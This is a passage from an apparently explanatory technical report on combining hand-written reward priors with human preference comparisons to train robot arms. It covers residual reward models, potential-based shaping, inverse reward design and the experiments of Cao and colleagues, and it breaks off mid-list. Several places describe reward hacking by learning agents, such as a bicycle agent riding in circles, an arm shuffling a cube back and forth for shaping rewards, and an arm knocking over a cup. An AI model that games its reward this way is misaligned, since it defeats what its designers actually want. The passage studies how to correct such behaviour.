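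This describes the lobby more accurately than treating the hand-written reward as a prior with an error in it. If visitors answered enough comparisons, a fitted correction would cancel the owner's wish for speed wherever the visitors disagreed with it. Treating the objectives as competing keeps both, and someone with the authority has to choose the balance. For the cube, the same treatment would have the engineer consider how many broken cups to accept for a faster push, although nobody asked for faster pushes that break cups.

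Weights are a poor tool for choosing some compromises. Suppose the robot can take one of three routes:

| Route | Score for speed | Score for comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the crowd | 0 | −10 |
| Around the edge of the lobby | −10 | 0 |
| Through the gaps between people | −6 | −6 |

The route through the gaps is Pareto optimal among the three, but no weighted sum selects it, because it beats the crowd route only if comfort has more than 1.5 times the weight of speed and beats the edge route only if comfort has less than two thirds the weight of speed. A robot that tossed a coin between the crowd and edge routes would average −5 on both scores, which is better than the gaps route, but it would still go through the crowd half the time. The owner can instead set a limit, such as a minimum comfort score of −7, and ask for the fastest route that meets it.

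### Pre-training a reward network and fine-tuning it

An engineer can also first train the reward network to reproduce whatever prior knowledge is available, and then continue training it on preference comparisons.

Cao and colleagues tried fine-tuning a starting reward on comparisons in the button-pressing task. They learned the starting reward from 50 demonstrations by a robot trained on the true reward, rather than writing it as a formula. To do this they used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a network to tell the demonstrated behaviour from the learning robot's own. The fine-tuned reward led to a success rate of 20%, while the residual model, which kept the same kind of reward as a fixed prior, reached 100%.

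Cao and colleagues' explanation concerns the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training step's change to a network. They describe the pre-training loss as a squared error, whereas learning from comparisons uses cross-entropy, and the two losses produce gradients of different scale and direction. When they switched losses at step 400,000, the gradient dropped to almost zero and the reward stopped changing. The residual model avoids the switch because its correction is trained on cross-entropy from the start and its prior is never retrained.

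The measurement shows that learning stalled at the switch, but other causes could produce the same stall. Pre-training may have left the network with near-certain predictions or bounded outputs at their limits, and either leaves almost no gradient. If so, rescaling the pre-trained network might help more than a new architecture.

The test also doesn't show how well fine-tuning works for a hand-written reward. Demonstrations cover only a small part of the possible situations, whereas a formula gives a reward in all of them, so a program can use it to answer any number of artificial comparisons. If the engineer pre-trains the network on those comparisons, with the Bradley-Terry probabilities as labels, pre-training and fine-tuning both use cross-entropy loss.

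The network could still forget the formula, because comparisons about the cup change weights that it also uses for the far corner of the table, and nothing keeps the reward there close to the formula. In a residual model, the correction can also be wrong in that corner, but the prior itself does not change.

Fine-tuning makes most sense when the earlier knowledge is itself a set of comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh, for instance, pre-trained on comparisons from related tasks. Such comparisons come with no formula that could serve as a fixed prior, and the loss stays the same when people start giving comparisons for the new task.

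### Paying for progress

All the methods so far let the prior influence which behaviour is best. *Potential-based shaping* uses it only to speed up learning. The engineer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state that is higher in more promising states, such as the negative distance between cube and mark. When the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus

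$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the number slightly below 1 by which each later reward counts less than the one before. The robot thus earns something for getting closer instead of for being close.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition never changes which policies are optimal. The reason is that the sum over an attempt collapses:

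$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The $\Phi$ term for every state between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. As the attempt goes on, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The robot can't affect where it started, so every policy gains the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

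With the cube at 40 cm and $\gamma=0.99$, four pushes of 10 cm earn 0.103, 0.102, 0.101 and 0.100, whose discounted sum is 0.4. An arm that never touches the cube earns $0.01\times 0.4=0.004$ at every step, and over an endless attempt the discounted sum is also 0.4. Shaping therefore gives neither behaviour an advantage in total, but pushing earns the 0.4 within four steps, which helps a training algorithm that can't yet estimate rewards far ahead.

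When an attempt stops after a fixed number of steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and it depends on where the cube ends up. To keep the guarantee, the engineer sets the potential to zero at the end of every attempt.

Without discounting, the shaping rewards over a segment add up to $\Phi(\text{end})-\Phi(\text{start})$, regardless of the path between them, so a segment that ends where it began receives nothing. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give this as the intuition behind the theorem, since a hint that rewards going round in a loop encourages the robot to do so forever. In one early experiment, a program that received a bonus for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles. Similarly, an arm that receives 0.1 for each 10 cm of progress, and loses nothing when it pulls the cube back, can keep collecting rewards by moving the cube back and forth.

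Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. The hovering problem is an example.

Shaping is still common in simulations. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses it to train a simulated person who receives a reward only for reaching a goal cell in a grid. The potential is minus the number of horizontal and vertical steps to that cell.

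### Shaping and comparisons

Rewards for progress predict people's preferences poorly. Suppose that in one 50-step segment the arm pushes the cube from 40 cm to 30 cm from the mark, and in another the cube rests 1 cm from the mark. Without discounting, the shaping rewards sum to 0.10 for the first segment and 0 for the second, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts a slight preference for the first. Most people would prefer the second, because the cube is almost at the mark. With plain distance as the prior, the second segment's total reward is higher by about 17.

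It is therefore better to leave shaping out when fitting the comparisons and add it only when training the policy. This gives a weighted sum without the double-counting problem, and at any weight, the best policy is still the one that is best under the learned reward. However, the reward model then has to learn the whole task from the comparisons, including where the cube belongs.

That suggests splitting the pushing reward. The object-to-goal term describes what the person wants, so it belongs in the prior, where it reduces the number of comparisons needed. The hand-to-object term is only guidance and could become a shaping potential.

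The roles can also be reversed, so that the learned reward supports the written one. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a vision-language model answers the comparisons, and a network trained on its answers is used to shape another reward. This suits a written reward that is correct but rarely given, such as 1 when the cube is on the mark and the cup is still standing. Wrong answers can then slow training down, but they don't change which behaviour is best. The paper also mentions a loss based on absolute errors, which is less sensitive to wrong labels than cross-entropy.

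The theorem applies only to the best policy and doesn't guarantee that training will find it, as Andrychowicz and colleagues found when they rewarded decreases in distance. A potential based on straight-line distance still penalizes the arm for backing away from the wrong side of the cube, even though later rewards offset the penalty.

### The formula as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what its author wanted in the situations they had in mind, and as little evidence about anything else. For example, an engineer who tested a distance reward on an empty table had no reason to think about cups, so the reward is little evidence of how the robot should treat them.

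The method needs an assumption about how engineers choose formulas. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the assumption is that they are likely to choose a formula if it leads to behaviour with a high true reward in the training environment. One way to write this is

$$P(r^0 \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, G_r(r^0)\big),$$

where $G_r(r^0)$ is the return under the true reward $r$ that a robot trained on $r^0$ would earn in that environment. The number $\beta$ expresses how reliably the engineer picks good formulas. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each candidate true reward, given the formula that the engineer wrote.

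Suppose there are two candidates. In one, only the distance matters. In the other, knocking over a cup also costs 2. On an empty table, both give the same return to every behaviour, so the engineer would have been equally likely to write the distance formula in either case. The formula therefore leaves the odds between them exactly where they were. When a cup appears, the robot can compare its options under both candidates:

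| Behaviour | Only distance matters | The cup matters too | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight push | −0.60 | −2.60 | −2.60 |
| Detour | −0.89 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Not moving | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour even if none of the comparisons involve cups. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with this kind of risk-averse planning and report that the combination reduces harmful side effects and reward hacking.

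However, planning for the worst case can make the robot too cautious. If the formula was written on a table without paper and a sheet of paper now lies on the detour, a third candidate might subtract 2 for touching the paper. The worst case for the detour is then −2.89, and the robot prefers not to move. This problem could be common on a cluttered table, where almost every path crosses something new.

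The method also relies on the engineer having written a formula that works at least in the training environment, which many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study failed to do. A small $\beta$ allows for such mistakes, but then the formula provides less evidence. Turning the proportionality into a probability is also demanding, because the software has to calculate how well a robot would do with every other formula the engineer might have written. That is manageable for a weighted sum of a few distances, but not for a neural network.

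Inverse reward design is most useful when the robot will meet new objects and nobody will be there to answer questions. If people are available, their comparisons can update the same probabilities. Inverse reward design also suggests a refinement to the residual model, whose Bayesian derivation crudely assumes that the formula's error has the same variance everywhere. An engineer could instead assume a small variance in situations like those of the original tests and a large one near unfamiliar objects. It would then take far fewer contrary answers to outweigh the formula near a cup.

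### Training the policy without a reward model

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, turn the written reward into comparisons so that both sources have the same form. Their algorithm, Dual-Feedback Actor, then trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

In its basic form, a person compares two actions in the same state. The algorithm predicts their choice from the probabilities $\pi$ with which the policy itself would take each action:

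$$P(a \succ b \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)^\alpha}{\pi(a\mid s)^\alpha + \pi(b\mid s)^\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, a policy that moves the hand left 60% of the time and right 20% of the time predicts that 75% of people prefer left. Training raises the probability of the actions people preferred. To compare whole trajectories, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the actions in each one.

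The written reward influences training through the *Q-value*, an estimate of the return after a given action. For each state in a sample from the replay buffer, the software compares the action the robot chose there with the action it chose in the most similar stored state. It labels the action with the higher Q-value as preferred and trains on this artificial comparison like any other.

Only the order of the Q-values matters, so a reward in metres gives the same comparisons as one in millimetres. But this also discards how much better the better option is, so a slightly shorter path counts as much as a saved cup.

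Khorasani and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the policy that minimises this loss is the one SAC would find. One assumption is that the better action wins with a probability that grows with the difference in Q-values, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The artificial comparisons break this assumption because the action with the higher Q-value always wins, so the support for them is mainly experimental. The algorithm matched or beat SAC on standard simulated control tasks, and trained more smoothly, using only artificial comparisons. In a small grid world, with only simulated human answers, it learned faster than methods that first fit a reward model. Each answer in the main grid-world result was the majority vote of 500 simulated people, but smaller panels gave a similar pattern.

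Neither experiment tests a written reward that disagrees with people, as the one in the cup example does. When the two sources conflict, the result depends on how many comparisons come from each. If three artificial comparisons favour the straight push for every human one that favours the detour, a policy with only these two options and $\alpha=1$ ends up choosing the straight push 75% of the time. The software creates 256 artificial comparisons at every training step, so a few hundred human answers would have little effect unless the engineer gave them extra weight. That weight is as hard to choose as the one in a weighted sum.

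The method is suitable when the written reward is correct but incomplete and people's answers supply what is missing. It is less suitable when the engineer needs to find out why the arm behaves as it does, because there is no combined reward to examine.

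## How many comparisons the prior saves, and which prior helps most

Most of the evidence on how much a hand-written prior helps a robot arm comes from Cao and colleagues' paper on residual reward models, first posted in July 2025 and since revised. Both versions use a fixed prior plus a correction fitted to comparisons. They differ in some of the priors, the number of runs and the measure of success, and these differences alone make some results look much stronger in one version than in the other.

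### The standard test

The arm tasks, taken from Meta-World, are pressing a button, opening a door, unlocking a door and sweeping a puck into a hole. Some tests add opening a window. Each attempt lasts 500 steps. A scripted teacher that makes no mistakes answers 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps (ten attempts), for a total of 5,000 comparisons over 500,000 steps. The sweeping task gets 10,000 comparisons.

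The main baseline is PEBBLE, which keeps its exploration phase and receives the same number of answers. The experiments also include SAC trained directly on the true reward, which indicates how fast the arm could learn if nobody had to teach it the reward.

For the current version, Cao and colleagues ran each method ten times and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. This keeps a single outlier from distorting the result, but a method that fails outright in two runs out of ten can still score 100%. One of their charts compares all methods at the first step where any method other than SAC has reached full success in eight of its ten runs. This favours the fastest method, because it determines which step is used.

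### Which distance to reward

The first version has the most useful figures on the choice of distance. They are success rates averaged over all of training, with five runs per method. The last column shows how much of the gap between PEBBLE and the true reward each prior closes.

| Reward | Success averaged over training | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, no prior | 64.4% | 0% |
| Object-to-goal prior | 69.9% | 22% |
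| Hand-to-object prior | 76.3% | 48% |
| Sum of both | 77.8% | 54% |
| True reward | 89.0% | 100% |

A success rate averaged over training depends on both how fast a method learns and how well it does in the end. An arm that always fails for the first 100,000 of 500,000 steps and always succeeds afterwards scores 80%. So the 89% for the true reward doesn't mean that the trained arm misses the button 11% of the time.

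The averages give a rough estimate of how many comparisons the prior saves. Suppose each arm switches from never succeeding to always succeeding at a single step. In a run of 500,000 steps, PEBBLE's average of 64.4% would put the switch at step 178,000, after about 1,780 comparisons. With the sum of both distances as the prior, the switch would come at step 111,000, after about 1,110 comparisons, which is 38% fewer. Real learning curves rise gradually, so this only indicates the approximate size of the saving.

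The hand-to-object term helps about twice as much as the object-to-goal term, although object-to-goal describes the task. Cao and colleagues conclude that the prior should reward the first step of the task. With the object-to-goal term alone, the arm has to learn from comparisons to reach for the cube before it can learn anything from them about the mark. With the hand-to-object term, it learns to reach from the prior instead. Once the arm regularly touches the cube, the clips differ in where the cube ends up, and the answers start to give information about the goal.

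The data support the rule only weakly. The confidence intervals overlap, and on Window-open the order is reversed, with 89.8% for object-to-goal and 87.6% for hand-to-object. This reversal is weak evidence against the rule, because a two-point difference with five runs per prior could easily be chance, and the task seems easy enough with either prior to leave little room for improvement. The differences that favour the rule may also be due to chance.

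The hand-to-object term may also have an advantage because the hand stays near the object until the end in all of these tasks, so the term never works against the task after the first step. The results here would be the same whether the term helps because it rewards the first step or because it is never badly wrong.

A prior for the camera-based version of Sweep-into helps to separate the two. The robot doesn't know where the puck is after it starts moving, so GPT-5 wrote a reward from the hand's position alone:

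$$r^0 = 2\,\mathrm{clip}\big(0.1\,p_{\text{goal}} + 0.9\,p_{\text{puck}},\; 0,\; 1\big) - 1.$$

$p_{\text{goal}}$ is the fraction of the hand's starting distance to the goal that it has covered, and $p_{\text{puck}}$ is the same fraction for its distance to the puck's starting position. The clip keeps the weighted sum between 0 and 1. Nine tenths of the weight is on the first step.

Suppose the hand, puck and hole lie on a line, 20 cm apart. The prior is −1 at the start and rises to 0.9 when the hand reaches the puck. As the hand sweeps the puck to the hole, it moves away from the puck's starting position, so the prior falls to −0.8. The correction has to make up this loss of 1.7 per step, which is close to the maximum of 2 that its bound allows.

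Even so, this prior did better than PEBBLE, and the residual model learned to sweep the puck into the hole. A prior can therefore help by getting the arm through the first step, even if it works against the second. This result supports the rule better than the averages do, though it comes from a single task. For most arm tasks, the sum of both distances is the simple choice, since it scored highest and the second term takes one more line of code.

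### Written, generated and demonstrated priors

The current version compares hand-written priors with rewards written by GPT-5 and rewards learned from demonstrations. No source of priors is best everywhere.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Arm tasks with known object positions | GPT-5's rewards did best, followed by distances, then demonstrations |
| Arm tasks with a camera | Demonstrations did best, followed by GPT-5's rewards, then the penalty for leaving a region |
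| Two-legged walking | A reward for staying upright worked faster than GPT-5's reward |
| Four-legged walking | Demonstrations gave a higher return, but results varied widely between runs |

The demonstrated priors are less practical than the table suggests, because the demonstrations come from a robot trained on the true reward, which an engineer doesn't have. Cao and colleagues recorded 50 attempts for each task with known positions. For the camera-based tasks, they recorded 100 for the button and 500 for sweeping, which is harder. Learning a reward from these attempts then took a million steps of simulated training, twice the length of a standard run, before the first comparison.

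With a camera, part of the demonstrated prior's advantage comes from its image encoder rather than its reward. The run that uses this prior inherits an encoder that has already learned to extract useful features from pictures of the task. When Cao and colleagues gave the same encoder to the other methods, the region penalty and GPT-5's reward improved and overtook the demonstrated prior, which still learned quickly. PEBBLE still performed poorly with the encoder, especially at sweeping. A good encoder therefore explains much of the difference between the priors, but not the advantage they all have over PEBBLE.

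For walking, the hand-written prior is $(u-1)/2$, where $u$ is the uprightness of the torso. It is 0 for an upright robot and −1 for an inverted one. It doesn't reward moving forward, so the reward model has to learn that entirely from comparisons, 500 for the two-legged walker and 1,000 for the four-legged one. Staying upright is a sensible first step towards walking, and unlike GPT-5's formula, this prior doesn't penalise walking faster than the target speed.

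### Smaller feedback budgets

The teacher answers every 5,000 steps even when the reward model has little left to learn, so a prior that speeds up learning on this generous schedule doesn't necessarily reduce the number of comparisons needed. Cao and colleagues therefore cut the total number of comparisons on Button-press, either by asking for fewer each time or by asking less often. The table also gives the time a person would need at three to five seconds per answer, the speed of Christiano's contractors.

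| Schedule | Comparisons in 500,000 steps | Answering time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 every 5,000 steps | 5,000 | 4–7 hours |
| 25 every 5,000 steps | 2,500 | 2–3.5 hours |
| 50 every 10,000 steps | 2,500 | 2–3.5 hours |
| 50 every 20,000 steps | 1,250 | 1–1.7 hours |
| 10 every 5,000 steps | 1,000 | 50–80 minutes |
| 5 every 5,000 steps | 500 | 25–40 minutes |

In the first version, with 1,000 comparisons, PEBBLE reached 59% success and the residual model with a hand-written prior reached 97.3%. A fifth of the standard budget was enough for nearly full success on this task, cutting the comparison work from most of a day to about an hour.

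The current version gives ranges. With a distance prior or one of GPT-5's rewards, success stayed at 85% or more on every reduced schedule. PEBBLE fell below 60% with batches of five and with feedback every 20,000 steps. (The text names batches of five as the point where PEBBLE drops below 60%, but by the first version's figures it was already there with batches of ten.)

The schedules also differ in ways the totals don't show. With 50 comparisons every 20,000 steps, the arm makes 40 attempts before anyone can correct it, and it spends all 40 learning to exploit any loophole in the reward. With ten comparisons every 5,000 steps, it makes ten attempts between corrections, but someone has to come back 100 times, for less than a minute each time. PEBBLE did badly on both schedules, so having too few answers probably hurts it more than their timing does.

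The prior learned from demonstrations did less well with small batches, because demonstrations cover few of the situations an untrained arm gets into and the comparisons have to cover the rest. When feedback is scarce, a hand-written formula that is roughly right everywhere seems to help more than a reward that is accurate along one good path.

Cao and colleagues also added priors to two later methods designed to need fewer comparisons. SURF uses the reward model's confident predictions to label extra pairs of segments. MRN (Meta-Reward-Net) also adjusts the reward model according to how well the robot's estimates of future reward agree with the comparisons. The SURF tests used 2,000 comparisons for Button-press and 5,000 for Sweep-into, and the MRN tests used 1,000 for Door-open and 100 for Button-press. The prior helped in all four cases, so it can help methods that are newer than PEBBLE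 and already use their comparisons well.

Button-press is a favourable test, however, because the button moves along one line and the two distances describe almost the whole task. The fivefold saving probably won't carry over to a task like pushing a cube around a cup, where the reward model has to learn something from the comparisons that the prior doesn't contain.

### How much the prior does alone

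Cao and colleagues tested whether the priors were good enough to train on without any comparisons, which could explain a large advantage over PEBBLE. They trained SAC on several priors alone, including each distance by itself and a sparse reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. None of these runs got past 60% on Button-press and Door-unlock. With comparisons added, even the hand-to-object distance and the sparse reward led to 100%.

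But those priors are deliberately incomplete. In the first version, the sum of both distances was enough on its own to solve several of the tasks. On these tasks, the residual model's lead over PEBBLE shows that the engineer wrote a good reward, but it is little evidence of the value of combining that reward with comparisons, because the engineer could have trained the arm on the reward alone and collected no comparisons.

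The results are more convincing when the prior fails on its own. In the camera experiments, DrQ-v2, a training algorithm for images, replaces SAC. Training it on the prior alone left success near 0% on both Button-press and Sweep-into. The residual model solved Button-press with 5,000 comparisons and Sweep-into with 10,000. PEBBLE did poorly with the same comparisons and no prior, so neither source was enough by itself. The camera experiments are also the most like a real table, where the robot isn't given exact positions.

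Training a policy on the prior alone first is therefore worthwhile, because it requires no human comparisons and shows which part of the task the reward model must still learn from them. If the arm already succeeds, people can use their comparisons for things like the cup.

### A prior that contains nothing, or the opposite

Replacing the prior with zero turns the residual model into PEBBLE without its exploration phase. This version did slightly worse than PEBBLE at first. A prior of random values on the same scale as the correction did surprisingly little harm.

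Noise of this kind does less damage than its size suggests. If the values are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and change at every step, they typically shift the difference in total reward between two 50-step segments by about 6, enough to make the model nearly certain of the wrong answer. But the correction network receives the random value as an input, so it can learn to subtract most of it. The rest averages out over many attempts because it favours no behaviour over any other.

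A negated prior is a harder test because it favours the wrong behaviour, rewarding the agent for staying away instead of getting close. SAC trained on this prior alone learns nothing useful, but the residual model still reached 100%.

Take the button from the earlier example, where the hand starts 25 cm away and the button has to travel 4 cm. The correction can restore the original reward by subtracting twice the prior:

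| Situation | Negated prior | Correction | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.29 | −0.58 | −0.29 |
| Hand on the button | 0.04 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Button pressed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these corrections fit between −1 and 1, and because the network takes the prior's value as an input, it only has to learn that lower values are better. The teacher's answers are strong evidence of this. If the hand is 5 cm from the button in one segment and 15 cm in another, the negated prior gives the teacher's choice a probability of less than 1%, so each such answer produces nearly the largest possible update.

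Cao and colleagues' measurements fit this account. For about the first 30,000 steps, which used about 300 comparisons, the combined reward was mostly the negated prior. By step 50,000, after about 500 comparisons, the reward model agreed with the true reward on nearly every pair. The correction then became larger than the prior, and the arm learned the task.

A prior that is always wrong contains as much information as one that is always right, and the model only has to learn its sign. Even so, the residual model with a negated prior learned more slowly than PEBBLE on Door-unlock, in ten runs of a million steps. An arm that avoids the lock in its first attempts produces few clips that could be used to teach it about the lock, and it has no exploration phase to make up for that.

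This result doesn't show that the method tolerates bad priors in general. Engineers do get signs wrong, but they more often measure the distance to the wrong mark or leave the cup out of the reward. No function of the prior's value can repair those errors, because two situations with the same value can deserve very different rewards. The prior gives a cube 20 cm from the mark the same reward whether the cube is on an empty patch of table or pressed against the cup. The correction then has to be learned from the state itself, which takes more comparisons, and the method does less well on benchmarks built around reward hacking.

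### Wrong answers

In the results so far, the scripted teacher made no mistakes. On Button-press, Cao and colleagues also tried two of the unreliable teachers from the B-Pref benchmark: the stochastic teacher, which chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the mistaken teacher, which flips a fixed share of its answers. *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for noisy comparisons, defines the mistaken teacher the same way.

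The mistaken teacher's flipped answers do more damage than the stochastic teacher's errors. Meta-World's true reward goes up to about 10 per step. If one segment is better by just 0.1 per step, the sums over 50 steps differ by 5, and the stochastic teacher chooses correctly 99.3% of the time. It errs mostly on nearly equal pairs, where the error hardly matters. The mistaken teacher is equally likely to err on any pair, so it sometimes prefers an arm waving in the air to one pressing the button.

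The current version gives these success rates at the end of training:

| Method | Stochastic teacher | 10% flipped | 15% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC on the true reward | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Baseline without a prior | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Distance prior | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5's prior | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Prior from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

At 10% flipped answers, the distance prior appears to raise success by 83 percentage points, from a baseline of 16%. The gain at 10% was small in the first version, mainly because the baseline was different. The first version compared the residual model with PEBBLE and averaged success over training. The current version uses MRN as the baseline for the tests with flipped answers and reports only the final success rate. PEBBLE does much better than MRN's 16% at the same error rate, so an engineer who plans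 to add a prior to PEBBLE should expect a gain closer to the one in the first version.

MRN may also have been trained on fewer answers. It received only 100 comparisons on Button-press in the test of later methods, and it is unclear whether the test with flipped answers used the same budget. If it did, MRN had about ten wrong answers and only 90 right ones to outweigh them, whereas PEBBLE's standard budget has 500 wrong answers and 4,500 right ones.

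The scores in the stochastic-teacher column do come from PEBBLE, after 300,000 steps. There is no score for PEBBLE with a perfect teacher after the same number of steps, so some of the 27-point gap probably comes from PEBBLE's slower learning and would exist without any noise.

Going from 10% to 15% flipped answers halves the success rate with a distance prior. In principle it shouldn't matter that much. Suppose the teacher flips a fraction $\epsilon$ of its answers and the better segment is always clear. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model would learn a difference between the two segments of

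$$\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon},$$

which is 2.2 at 10% and 1.7 at 15%. The better segment still wins in both cases, by a slightly smaller margin. With a limited number of comparisons, though, a network that trains on them over and over can fit the wrong ones too, by giving high rewards to whatever happened to appear in those clips. The arm then goes looking for those rewards.

The prior only partly protects against flipped answers, because a flipped answer about a pair it ranks correctly produces a much larger update than a correct answer does. Bounding the correction doesn't help much either, since the correction can easily outweigh a distance in metres. The prior does provide a sensible reward in the first attempts and a starting point that correct answers keep pulling the model back towards, but this was no longer enough when 15% of answers were flipped.

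Cao and colleagues didn't compare the residual model with methods designed to handle wrong answers, such as *RIME*, so it isn't known whether a prior works better than filtering out suspicious answers, or whether doing both would help.

### Five volunteers

Only one of their experiments used people. Five volunteers answered 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, in batches of 20 every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps. At the usual pace, answering takes 20 to 33 minutes, so an engineer could do it in one sitting if the simulator is fast enough. Across five runs, the residual model learned faster than PEBBLE and reached higher success rates.

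The prior for this test is the object-to-goal distance in the first version and the hand-to-object distance in the current one. With a scripted teacher, the two priors differed by only about two points on this task, so the discrepancy matters little for judging how much the prior helped. But because it is unclear which prior was used, the experiment can't count as evidence for rewarding the first step.

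A more troubling problem is that the volunteers saw the two clips side by side with each one's total reward above it, as a reference for pairs that were hard to judge. A teacher working with a real table wouldn't have that number. Cao and colleagues point to comparisons in which most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. These comparisons show that the volunteers didn't simply copy the number, but not how often they relied on it to decide close calls.

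The volunteers were also told to avoid ties so that every question would produce an answer, which may have been a mistake. In the B-Pref tests, Lee and colleagues found that a scripted teacher that declared close pairs equal, or skipped pairs in which both segments were poor, could be more useful on a difficult walking task than one that always picked the better segment. A forced choice between two equally poor segments is nearly random, but the reward model is still trained on it as a real preference.

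The study still improves on PEBBLE's own tests with people, in which Lee and colleagues did the teaching themselves. Five volunteers with a short practice round are more like the people who would teach a robot at work. But the lead over PEBBLE was on one task that is easy with either prior, so it doesn't show how well people can correct a prior that is wrong about something they care about.

### A real arm

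The last set of results comes from a Franka Panda robot arm. Cao and colleagues trained policies in a simulator that mirrored their set-up, with a scripted teacher giving preferences based on the true reward. They then ran the policies on the real arm without further training. An attempt succeeded if the cube's centre ended up within 5 cm of the goal's centre or, when the task was only to reach the cube, if the hand came within 5 cm of it.

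For reaching, the prior was the distance along one axis, so it ignored errors in the other two directions. For both pushing the cube and carrying it to a goal after picking it up, the prior was the distance from the hand to the object.

| Task | Training steps | PEBBLE | With the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Reach | 100,000 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Reach | 150,000 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
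| Push | 400,000 | 40.0% | 41.6% |
| Push | 600,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Push | 800,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick up and carry | 400,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Pick up and carry | 600,000 | 0% | 85.0% |
| Pick up and carry | 800,000 | 0% | 95.0% |

The first version describes each figure as the average of three training runs with 20 real attempts each, and the current version describes the same figures as the average of five runs. Three is more likely, because five runs would total 100 attempts and make every success rate a whole percentage, but 33.3%, 93.3% and 41.6% are not. Three runs total 60 attempts, and these rates correspond to 20, 56 and 25 successes.

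With three runs per method, only some of the differences are convincing. At 600,000 steps, the arm succeeded in 42 of 60 pushes with the prior and 30 of 60 with PEBBLE, but one good policy could account for the 12 extra successes. At the other two checkpoints for pushing, the methods differ by one and three successes. The prior may save some training on this task, but we can't tell how much from the table.

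When the task is picking up the cube, by contrast, PEBBLE failed all 180 attempts across the three checkpoints, while the residual model succeeded in 51 of 60 at 600,000 steps and 57 of 60 at 800,000. The arm has to bring its gripper to the cube and close it before any clip can show the cube in the air. The prior rewards that approach. This fits the idea that a prior helps most when the first step is hard to find by chance.

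The table of these success rates also lists returns, which are all negative. The true reward described for pushing and lifting can't be negative, because it is a sum of terms between 0 and 1 with positive weights. The returns must therefore measure something else, such as plain distances, so the success rates are safer to rely on.

The real-arm experiment tests whether the policies still work when moved from simulation to hardware, not whether a person could have taught them. At 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, a policy at the 600,000-step checkpoint has used 6,000 answers, which would take a person five to eight hours to give, whereas the volunteers gave 400. Nobody has yet shown that 400 human answers, added to a distance prior, are enough to teach a physical arm to lift a cube.

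## Correcting a badly wrong reward with few comparisons

Most of the priors in the arm experiments moved the robot in a useful direction, but a prior can also be wrong enough that a robot trained on it does something nobody wants. A few comparisons may then not reveal the problem, because they correct the reward only for the behavior they show.

### The chance of missing a flaw

Suppose the prior doesn't depend on the cup, and a fraction $p$ of randomly drawn pairs of clips show the arm hitting it. The chance that none of $n$ comparisons shows a hit is $(1-p)^n$.

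| Pairs that show the flaw | 100 comparisons miss it | 400 miss it | 1,000 miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 2% | Almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 67% | 37% |

The middle column matches the 400 comparisons that Cao and colleagues' volunteers gave. Reducing the chance of missing a flaw to below 5% takes about $3/p$ comparisons, which is 300 for the more common flaw and 3,000 for the rarer one. Seeing a flaw once isn't enough, because one comparison doesn't show that the cup was the reason for the preference.

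Once training on the prior has taught the arm to push, the flaw is no longer rare. Shang and colleagues proved a guarantee for errors about rare behaviour, but it stops applying early in training. Suppose, in the simplest version of their theory, that a behaviour has a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 and its reward is wrong by 2, the maximum. The theorem guarantees that the trained policy stays within 5 percentage points of the one the right reward would have produced, but only until time $T$, where $0.05/e^{10T} = 0.001$. That gives $T = 0.39$, and by then training can't have changed any answer's score by more than 0.2.

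If people keep comparing clips during training, later batches do contain the flaw that was too rare to see in earlier ones. But a comparison gives information about the cup only if one clip shows a hit and the other doesn't. When a share $q$ of clips show a hit, $2q(1-q)$ of random pairs differ in this way. Once the arm hits the cup in 99.5% of clips, only 1 pair in 100 is informative.

### Comparing the robot with a reference policy

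*Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) gets informative pairs by comparing the trained policy with a second one. Its method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), requires a *reference policy*, which is any existing policy whose behaviour people can compare with the robot's. It might follow hand-written rules or imitate a few demonstrations, and it doesn't have to be good. For the cube, it could be a scripted motion that goes round the cup but often leaves the cube short of the mark. If the trained arm always hits the cup and the scripted one never does, every pair is informative.

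Each round has five steps:

1. The software trains a policy on the current combined reward. In the first round the correction is zero, so this is the prior alone.
2. It records $k$ attempts by this policy and $k$ attempts by the reference policy.
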